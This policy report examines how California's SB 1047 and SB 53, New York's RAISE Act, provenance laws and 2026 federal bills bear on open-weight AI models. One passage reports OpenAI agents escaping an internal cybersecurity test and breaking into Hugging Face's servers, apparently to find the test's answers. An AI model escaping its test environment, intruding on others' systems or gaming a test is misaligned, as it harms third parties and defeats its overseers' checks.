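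Under the final text, the firm is the developer of a covered model because it passed both thresholds. The stranger has committed serious crimes but is not a developer, so the bill's safety duties fall only on the firm. The attack counts as a critical harm because the model helped cause more than $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. It would not count if the model only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, or if the firm's release did not materially enable the attack.

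To hold the firm liable, the attorney general would have to show that the firm broke one of its duties, not just that the attack happened. That would most likely be the duty to take reasonable care over safeguards or the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Critics thought an open developer would probably lose such a case. The developer would have known that anyone could remove the safeguards, so a jury might decide that publishing the weights was itself careless. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. Standard open licences disclaim liability, but this would not have protected the developer, because the bill's final text voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to users.

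Wiener replied that nearly all open-source developers would face "literally no requirements", and that the few above the threshold would only have to test for a handful of extreme dangers and take reasonable precautions. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favours the bill, adds that developers already have to take reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, and that judges would often ask whether the attacker could have done the same damage without the firm's model. Brookings accepts that a jury might find an open release careless, but argues that the bill would matter only where existing law did not already impose a similar standard.

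The outcome would depend mostly on what the firm did before publishing. If it had hired experts to remove the model's safeguards and use it to attack a test network, and they had found it little help, the firm would have a strong defence even after a disaster. If it had tested the model only with the safeguards in place, its defence would be weak, because the bill required a testing procedure that covered later modifications. If the tests had revealed a serious ability to attack power grids and the firm had published the model anyway, it would very likely lose.

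Although the critics were wrong that a developer would automatically be liable for a stranger's crime, they were right that the bill treated open and closed releases differently in practice. A jury might accept a hosting company's monitoring and filters as reasonable precautions, but an open developer can offer neither. The final text also listed a comparison with developers of similarly powerful models as one factor in judging reasonable care. If most of those developers were closed, the comparison might have counted against an open one.

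The supporters' appeal to existing law is also a little overstated. In an ordinary negligence case, a defendant can argue that a stranger's deliberate crime was the legal cause of the damage. SB 1047 counted harms that a model "materially enabled", which would probably have weakened that argument. It would also have allowed the attorney general to seek penalties on top of damages. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power, or $15 million in this example, though damages could have been far higher.

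A drafting problem makes the case less certain. The final text defined one kind of derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $2.50 is not a derivative. The drafters almost certainly meant the opposite, since the summary treats modified copies as derivatives and anyone who spends less than $10 million as free of duties. The firm's lawyers would have used the mistake, but it might not have protected the firm, because the firm had released the original covered model, which arguably enabled the attack, and still had a duty to assess the risks of later modifications.

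Brookings says that after the August amendments, the attorney general could sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent. The bill's final text sets that condition for most fines but not for injunctions, which it lists separately, so the attorney general might have been able to ask a court to stop a firm from releasing a model's weights.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May, before legislators removed the clauses that most alarmed open developers. The milder final version met more resistance. The Assembly passed it 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. By then, several prominent California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren and Nancy Pelosi, had publicly opposed it.

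In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. It applied strict standards, he said, to even the basic functions of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

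Newsom did not mention open source, model weights, the shutdown clause or liability for derivatives. His worry about curtailing innovation may have extended to open models, but he gave no sign of it. He rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's main objection was that the bill left out smaller models. Open-source developers had relied on its high threshold to keep nearly all of them outside the bill, so a law that followed his reasoning might have applied to many more open models.

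Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations. The bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called it a setback for responsible AI development around the world (*Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Newsom appointed a group of experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails", and TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* notes that Fei-Fei Li was among them. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53.

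### Verdict on the first text: deflected

The February text contained real obstacles to open releases. Developers had to make sure, as far as reasonably necessary, that users could not remove safeguards, and they remained responsible for derivatives no matter how much others changed them. The shutdown clause could be read as covering everyone's copies. Legislators removed or narrowed all three provisions after open-source supporters and business groups objected. The committee analysis discusses some of these objections, so the connection between the criticism and the changes is unusually well documented.

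Even the first version of the bill did not ban open models in general. No open model in early 2024 had been trained with close to 10^26 operations, and a developer that could make the safety determination would have been free to publish its model. The stronger predictions, such as LeCun's that open distribution would stop, overstated the effect of every version of the bill.

### Verdict on the final text: mistaken about a general ban, deflected on liability

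The final text of SB 1047 limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled, and the bill applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in compute. Even Llama 3.1 405B would not have been covered. People who still claimed in September that the bill required a kill switch in every downloaded model, or that it imposed safety duties on ordinary start-ups and academics, were mistaken.

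The warning about liability counts as deflected because the provision was still in the bill when Newsom vetoed it. This classification does not depend on his reasons, and his veto message gives no evidence that he was protecting open source. The bill would have given the developer of a future model with dangerous capabilities good reason to keep the weights private. Lofgren's prediction that developers would stop releasing open models was therefore plausible for the most dangerous models above the threshold and mistaken for the rest.

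## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a working group to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's three leaders, had warned that the bill would harm open-source development. The group reported in June 2025, and Scott Wiener wrote some of its recommendations into a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but rewrote it in 2026 to resemble California's.

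### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers must count the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes they make. Meta used about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, so it could have added about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP of training before the model reached that threshold.

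Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

| Duty or penalty | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and similar facts | Yes | Yes |
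| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to each model's report | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |
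| Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The last row of the table reflects the penalty clause, which applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that failed to report an incident would break the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under that clause.

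A safety framework explains how the company assesses and reduces "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The law sets no standard for the framework to meet. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called this a "very light-touch approach". Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025).

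### Publishing weights counts as deployment

Under SB 53, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by letting outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. This clearly includes publishing weights. The only exception is access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

An open developer above the threshold must publish a report, but it can do so on the day it releases the weights, and an ordinary model card with the required facts is enough. No official reviews the report before publication. The company must explain in its framework how it protects its weights from theft, but this requirement covers only "unreleased" weights. An open developer can also meet the duty to report incidents, because the 15-day deadline starts when it discovers an incident and the law does not require it to monitor copies run by others.

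The law could still restrict an open release by holding a company to its own promises. A large developer that breaks its published framework can be fined, even if the framework goes further than the law requires. In its first framework, from February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model it judged to be high-risk. Under SB 53, a company with that policy would violate state law if it published such a model anyway. It could change the policy first, but it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

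### What lawmakers left out

The final text of SB 1047 no longer included some of the clauses that most worried open developers, and SB 53 includes almost none of the rest.

| Issue | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down copies they control | No duty |
| Release | No release if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No restriction |
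| Liability | Developers must take reasonable care, with penalties tied to the cost of training | Fines for breaking the disclosure rules or the company's own framework |
| Derivatives | The developer must consider risks from cheaply modified copies | No duties for copies that others modify |
| Audits | Annual outside audit | None |

Two of these provisions nearly returned. In July 2025 the same committee proposed audits from 2030 and a duty to disclose whether the developer could shut down a model under its control. The committee stressed that the latter was "a disclosure requirement only", so an open developer could have answered that it had no control over published copies. Lawmakers removed both provisions by September. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New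 York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to industry lobbying.

The difference is clearest in the earlier example of a stranger who uses a modified open model to do $600 million of damage to a power grid. Under SB 53, if nobody was killed or injured, the developer would not have to report the attack, because the damage is below $1 billion and a person directed it. If a model acting alone had done $2 billion of damage, the developer would have to report it but would not have to pay for the harm under SB 53. A victim could still sue for negligence, since SB 53 leaves other laws in place.

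When developers assess catastrophic risk, they can disregard information that is already public only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". They cannot disregard a danger just because another company's open model already gives the same answers. The exemption is narrower than the marginal-risk test that many defenders of open models prefer, but it affects only what developers have to assess and disclose.

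### What critics predicted

Nobody prominent is known to have predicted that SB 53 would end open releases. The committee's September 2025 list of opponents does not include Mozilla, Hugging Face or EleutherAI, which had jointly warned about SB 1047. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz are not on the list either, although several technology trade associations are.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association came closest to repeating the old warning. They asked lawmakers to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated people have substantially modified. Without this, they wrote, "accountability will be muddled and innovation chilled", and they named open-source models among the things the bill should take into account. Lawmakers did not add the sentence. It would have been useful, but the duties already apply to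 models that the frontier developer itself trains and deploys. Someone who downloads a large model and fine-tunes it with little compute is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute that person used.

The same groups also objected that the bill exempted smaller companies from most duties. They pointed to DeepSeek as a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. Covering smaller companies would have extended the heavier duties to more open developers.

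After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step towards balanced regulation. Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, praised some of its provisions for start-ups, but warned that regulating how companies develop AI could squeeze start-ups out and entrench the largest firms. OpenAI had similarly argued in a letter to Newsom that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance but "early-stage teams often cannot". Under SB 53, an early-stage team that managed to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish about half a page of facts, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, all of which would cost very little compared with the training run.

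### New York's ban on risky releases

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its definition of deployment included making a model available for others to modify or copy. Developers did not need anyone's approval to deploy a model, but, as with SB 1047, an open developer could not have lowered a model's risk by monitoring its users. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

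The AI Alliance, a group founded by IBM and Meta to promote open AI, told New York lawmakers that the bill was unworkable. Investors also attacked it. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz argued on X that it would only hurt the United States while adversaries raced ahead. These were complaints about cost and competition more than predictions about open weights.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In a memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature finished passing the changes on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The changes removed the ban on risky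 releases before anyone had enforced it, replaced a test based on the cost of compute with California's $500 million revenue threshold, and reduced the maximum fine for a first violation to $1 million. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law differs from California's in two ways that could matter to open developers. It applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a foreign company might be covered once people in New York run its published weights. The amended law also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules, whereas California's lawmakers removed a similar power from SB 53. The department could require more paperwork, but it seems unlikely to use that power to restore a ban the legislature had just repealed.

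Illinois has since passed a third state law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Rules on provenance and training data

Two other California laws attracted less attention from open-source advocates but apply more directly to ordinary open models, because neither has a compute threshold.

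AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data if they make a system available to Californians. It took effect in January 2026 and, according to CalMatters' digest of SB 53, covers systems released since the start of 2022. The duty applies to both free and paid systems, and to people who substantially modify a system for public use. Such modification can include fine-tuning, so a hobbyist who publishes an adapted model may have to describe the data. The EU requires a similar training summary, and both requirements are easier to meet for developers who kept good records of their data.

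SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, is harder to reconcile with open weights. It requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to put a hidden marker in the images, video and audio those systems create. If such a company licenses its system to others, the licence must require them to keep the marker working. If the company learns that a licensee has disabled the marker, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Standard free licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable and let users change anything, so a company covered by the act could not easily publish an image model on those terms.

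A second law, AB 853, delayed the start of SB 942 from January to August 2026 and extended the rules to hosting sites. From 1 January 2027, a site that offers generative systems' weights or code for download may not knowingly host a system that does not place the required markers in its output. This could affect Hugging Face and GitHub directly, though the effect largely depends on how courts interpret "place". The original code for Stable Diffusion, an open image model, added an invisible watermark by default, but users could delete the line that added it. A host could reasonably argue that the published version complied, but it would have more trouble defending a version whose description advertised that the watermark had been removed.

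The markers are for images, video and audio, so the rule should not affect text-only models. But it is the only California law discussed here that could make a site take down open weights. It came from concern about deepfakes rather than catastrophic risk, and most of the well-known warnings about California were about a different bill.

### The first year

Several large developers had safety frameworks before SB 53 required them. In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic listed its own policy and similar ones at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. It is harder to tell whether companies follow them. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported.

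The first public accusation concerned a closed model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing state law but did not announce a penalty.

In a more serious incident in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main host of open models, apparently looking for the test's answers. State officials said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. SB 53 requires reports mainly when someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened, and it sets separate conditions for incidents involving deceptive models. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

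OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, then asked California to toughen it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted mandatory monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that these requirements could create a "moat" around established firms if they eventually applied to smaller ones. Open developers can monitor a model before release as well as closed ones can, so the main problem for them would be the cost.

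No developer is known to have responded to SB 53 by withholding an open release, moving one out of California or excluding Californians from a licence. This is weak evidence about the law's effect, because few open developers publish enough detail to show whether they trained their models with more than 10^26 FLOP, the law's threshold. However, developers above the threshold would only have had to make disclosures.

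Pressure for a stricter law is growing. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that Newsom had signed new legislation on independent audits by mid-September. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that on 7 December state lawmakers introduced a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. As with SB 1047, the effect on open developers will depend largely on whether the shutdown plans have to cover copies that other people have downloaded.

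### Federal attempts to override state laws

Many investors and technology companies wanted Congress to replace state AI laws with a single national standard. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, which left California free to pass SB 53.

President Trump tried another approach on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. He issued an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) advised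 California on how to implement it.

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and California may let companies follow federal incident-reporting rules instead of the state's if the federal rules are at least as strict. Overriding SB 53 would save large developers some paperwork, but the law is not known to have blocked any open release.

### Verdict: mistaken about SB 53, deflected in New York

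The business groups warned that SB 53 would chill innovation by leaving responsibility for modified models unclear. They were mistaken, because the law gives the original developer no duties for copies that unaffiliated people modify. McCune's warning was about start-ups in general, not just open source, but it would also be mistaken as a prediction about open releases. Even if an open model has been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, its developer could lawfully publish it with a report.

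The original RAISE Act contained a ban that could have kept the most dangerous models' weights private. Lawmakers removed it after critics objected, so warnings about that clause count as deflected. Hochul gave vagueness as the reason for removing it, and there is little evidence that concern for open models was the deciding factor.

California's rule for hosting sites is untested until January 2027.

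## Federal proposals in 2026 to restrict or license open models

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two closed AI models. In July officials were reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, and most of the AI industry lobbied against restrictions. By early December, members of Congress had written three bills that would let officials block the release of a dangerous model. One would create the kind of licence Jeremy Howard warned about in 2023.

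### Voluntary tests and a forced withdrawal

In June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) called the result a licensing system in practice.

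The withdrawal worked because Anthropic ran both models on computers it controlled and could cut off access. If it had published the weights, the order would have stopped only further downloads from Anthropic itself. People eventually downloaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 100,000 times a day. An order to withdraw a model that popular a week after release would have come after several hundred thousand downloads.

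Officials can't recall an open model once it is published, so if they want the same control they have over closed models, they have to approve it before release. A government that has started recalling closed models therefore has a practical reason to want to license open ones, even if it has nothing against open source.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if applied at the right chokepoints. For an American model, one obvious chokepoint is just before publication. Export controls govern what leaves the United States, so they don't cover Chinese weights coming in. Washington can restrict the chips that Chinese developers use for training, but this doesn't affect models they have already published.

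### Kimi K3 and the letter of 24 July

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, one of the year's most capable open-weight models. Reports followed that US officials were weighing a ban on Chinese open models. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, a post on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) compared the arguments for a ban to those politicians used against TikTok, and called them a mixture of national security claims and propaganda about China.

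The comparison with TikTok is imperfect. TikTok's owner can collect data from everyone who uses the service, but someone who downloads Kimi K3 can run it offline, which mostly removes the worry about data flowing to China. The remaining risks include a hidden flaw planted during training and slanted answers on subjects that matter to the Chinese government.

The industry replied on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an open letter organised by the chipmaker Nvidia. Its signatories argued that downloadable models widen access, strengthen competition, give users more control and contribute to security. They asked policymakers to address genuine risks through targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions. According to Slater (2026) in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations had signed by September.

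OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the first list of signatories. According to Masnick, their absence quickly became the main story about the letter. OpenAI and Google signed within days, but Anthropic did not.

This coalition was much broader than the one behind the 2023 letter to President Biden, which was dominated by investors and open developers. OpenAI and Google, which critics had accused in 2023 of wanting rules that would shut out open competitors, now publicly opposed sweeping restrictions. Both signed only after public pressure, so their signatures should not be given too much weight. Nvidia had a financial interest, because it sells the chips that people use to run open models and profits no matter who trained them.

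The request for "targeted measures" is also broad enough that a company could sign the letter and still support mandatory tests for open models that might help someone attack a power grid. Like Mozilla's 2023 joint statement, the letter defended a policy and made no prediction that anyone could check.

### Anthropic's position and its critics

Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, said it opposed banning them. Masnick answered that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", and that its attempt to explain itself was making things worse.

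The two positions can be compatible, because someone can sincerely oppose a ban and still favour conditions that no open developer can meet. A law could require developers to test, before publishing a model's weights, whether the model could help build a biological weapon with its safeguards removed. Most open developers could comply, and most open models would probably pass. If the law instead required safeguards that users could not remove, almost no capable open model could comply, because fine-tuning can undo them. Neither law would explicitly ban open models, but Masnick's charge would be fair only against the second.

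In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Safety advocates criticised the bill as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, and argued that it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than under existing law.

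That is some evidence against the theory that Anthropic wants the government to hold back its open competitors, since a company with that aim would want officials to have strong powers over releases. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in limiting such powers because two of its own models had recently been withdrawn, so the draft is better evidence of what it wanted for itself than of what it wanted for open models.

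### A testing framework for closed models only

The administration's testing framework followed in August. It covers only closed models and includes a statement that it does not restrict released open models. Officials were considering extending it to open models. No extension is known, but outsiders would struggle to tell because officials were still withholding details in early November, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026).

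This framework weighs more heavily on closed developers than on open ones, although critics had warned since 2023 that rules written for every developer would do the reverse. A closed developer that takes part may give the government a month of early access, while an open developer can publish as soon as it has finished its own tests. This gives a company that is undecided about releasing weights a small reason to release them.

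The exemption may not last, because the UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. If government testers found in January that a closed model could break into well-defended company networks, they could ask its developer to restrict access. At that pace, an open model with similar abilities would appear between May and August, without the government's tests and with safeguards that anyone could remove. Companies could use the months in between to repair the weaknesses that the closed model had exposed. But officials who thought the closed model needed restrictions would find it hard to explain why the open one did not.

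Extending voluntary tests to open models would be a modest burden for American developers, who could hand over the weights, wait up to 30 days and then publish. Chinese developers would have little reason to take part. The capable open models Hedlin lists include GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese. A voluntary scheme could therefore delay American open releases by up to a month without covering the models that worried officials most.

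The White House's SI Force has since also set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hiring an auditor is no harder for an open developer than for a closed one. The requirement would threaten open releases only if a bad audit could stop publication, or if auditors refused to approve any model whose safeguards users can remove.

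### Measures against Chinese models

Two proposals in Congress, section 1651 of the annual defence authorisation bill and the separate China FIREWALL Act, target Chinese models. Neither is known to have become law by early December. Restrictions are more likely to pass as part of the defence bill, because Congress passes one almost every year and members often attach unrelated measures to it. Sanctions are also possible.

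These proposals are easy to confuse with safety regulation, and some supporters cite both safety and other reasons. A good test is whether a rule depends on the developer's nationality. If a Chinese and an American open model are equally good at helping hackers, a safety rule should treat them alike. A rule that bans only the Chinese model is about security, trade or dependence on a rival country. It could still be justified, but it would not be an example of what the warnings about safety regulation predicted.

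A ban on Chinese models would also affect American open-source AI, even though it wouldn't restrict American weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese labs as the global default for open-weight AI. American developers who wanted to adapt a Chinese model would have to start from a different one, and a start-up that had built its product on Qwen would have to replace the model. A rule limited to government agencies and their contractors would be much less disruptive. It would also be much easier to enforce than a ban on downloads, which people could evade by sharing the files over BitTorrent.

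Opponents of a ban have suggested competing instead. Hedlin wants the United States to make developing safer open-weight models a national priority. The Manhattan Institute proposes a "safe harbor" for open weights, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet stated conditions. This would ease the worry about liability for modified copies, but its usefulness would depend on the conditions. Requiring developers to test their models with the safeguards removed would be reasonable, but no developer could meet a requirement to monitor every user.

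### From the Great American AI Act to the Senate talks

The December bills grew out of a debate that began before Kimi K3. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft known as the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

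Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this fast for Congress on any subject. The bill set requirements that increased with the developer's size, including model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of differing state ones. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said it focused on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

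Tiers based on developer size protect most open developers, because most are small, but they protect a large company such as Meta much less. They also make the number of duties depend more on the developer's size than on what its model can do, so a small team with an unusually dangerous model might have few duties before release.

On the same day, Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported on a separate bill from Representative Ted Lieu that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. As with SB 1047's shutdown clause, the effect on open developers would depend on whether an order covered copies that other people had downloaded.

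In September, a group of senators negotiating a broader law were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

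The final version of SB 1047 had a similar standard, but under the Senate plan an official could ask for proof before any harm occurred. A developer of open models could share its test results but couldn't show that it was monitoring for misuse.

Many investors had campaigned for a federal law to replace state laws, arguing that the states threatened innovation. But open developers might have been worse off under the proposed federal law. It would have allowed releases to be blocked, whereas California's SB 53, which it would have replaced, requires disclosure but gives no one that power.

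### The bills of autumn

By December the proposals had become stricter. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of their SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to a notice from Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff followed with the MONITOR Act a day later. Trahan had already revised the FRONTIER Act, this time without Obernolte as a formal partner. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

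Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026).

| Bill | Who would test models | Safety standard | How it could stop a release |
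|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set by the government and binding | The commerce secretary could block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval under a licensing system | No advanced model could come out without approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard | The government could block a dangerous model |
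| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No test would make a banned system lawful | Outright prohibition | The law itself would forbid the system |

Hashim and colleagues mention no exemption for open weights in their comparison of the first three bills. The bills may still contain one, but that would be surprising in legislation meant to stop dangerous models from spreading. Publishing weights is the most complete form of release, so a general power to block releases would cover open weights unless the bill exempted them.

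The MONITOR Act comes closest to the law Howard feared. Its effect on open models would depend on what evidence regulators accepted before approving a release they could not reverse. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. That seems right for closed models, but the bill would be a much larger change for open models, which the administration's framework leaves out.

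Both the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts rely on independent verifiers, which could make approval harder for open developers to get. In a press release on Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the organisation Fathom, endorsed the FRONTIER Act because he wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Verifiers would charge more to approve open weights, or decline the work, if they might have to answer for copies nobody can monitor or correct. Competition could help open developers if some firms specialised in open models, but it might also reward verifiers that approve too much.

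The FRONTIER Act contains no binding standards. This would spare developers a detailed set of federal rules, but open developers would also have less idea in advance of what officials would consider too dangerous to publish. That uncertainty matters more for open weights because developers cannot fix the problem after release.

### How the SAFE draft would apply to an open model

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test a model before the company deployed it, even internally, and the model would have to meet federal safety standards. The effect on open weights would depend mostly on those standards, which the Commerce Department would write later.

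Officials could set a limit on how much a model may help an attacker after fine-tuning, a limit many open models would meet, or they could require safeguards that users cannot remove. This choice would affect open developers more than most of the text Congress votes on.

The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. For example, a logistics firm might download an open model, fine-tune it and use it as an agent to look for weaknesses in its own network. The agent could go beyond the test and damage a hospital's computers. Nobody told it to attack the hospital, so the liability clause seems meant for this kind of accident.

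The developer of a closed model might have noticed the attack and cut the firm off, but an open developer would probably learn about it from the news. If the law treated the fine-tuned copy as the original developer's model, that developer would be liable for an attack it could neither see nor stop. It would face much less legal risk if responsibility passed to the firm that modified and ran the model. SB 1047's drafters spent months on this question and settled on a threshold of $10 million in fine-tuning costs.

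If the firm had instead used the agent to attack the hospital deliberately, a clause about unintended actions might not apply, because the person running the model would have intended the attack. In that respect the draft could be less strict with open developers than SB 1047, which was largely concerned with people who misuse a model on purpose.

Another provision would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into training. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of their research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. An open developer could follow these rules as easily as a closed one, because they concern work done before release. But if the limits slowed American companies and not Chinese ones,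 the strongest Chinese open models would catch up with the American frontier sooner, and the argument over banning them would intensify.

Most of the draft, including the main testing rules, would take effect 18 months after enactment, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

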